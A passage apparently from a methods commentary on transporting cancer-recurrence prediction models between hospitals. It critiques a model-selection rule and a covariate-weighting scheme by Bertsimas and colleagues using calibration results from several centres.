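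Among patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, 22% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore were alive and free of cancer after five years, compared with 62% in Graz, Austria. The researchers measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The Johns Hopkins model had a gap of under 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where about 25% of patients remained free of cancer, but nearly 35 points in Graz. Testing it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have suggested that it worked everywhere.

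For every target group treated with surgery alone, the rule picked the model with the smallest or second-smallest calibration gap. Across all pairs of these groups, the correlation between the difference in outcome rates and the calibration gap was 0.80.

Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic. A model's average prediction tends to stay near the outcome rate of its training patients unless the inputs explain the difference between sites, and the calibration gap can't be smaller than the error in that average. The rule is therefore a rough substitute for adjusting the intercept, and it requires the hospital to know its own outcome rate, which is most of what an intercept adjustment needs. A hospital that knows its rate could instead take the model that ranks patients best and correct its average prediction. Bertsimas and colleagues proposed their rule for cases where recalibration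 isn't feasible, and did not compare the two approaches.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, another centre with low recurrence, but nearly all its predictions there fell between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

For developers who don't know where their model will be used, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest weighting the training patients to resemble those in a published meta-analysis. They sort patients into eight bands of predicted risk and weight each band by its estimated share in the wider population, divided by its share in the training data. This improved average calibration for three of the five training groups treated with surgery alone and four of the five treated with surgery and chemotherapy, with almost no effect on how well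 the models ranked patients by risk.

They describe these weights as a correction for concept shift, but a patient's band depends only on the inputs. Two patients with the same inputs get the same weight whether or not their cancer returned, so the weights don't change the risk at given inputs. The weights more likely improved the results because the models were too simple to fit every band well, which is when weighting for covariate shift helps.
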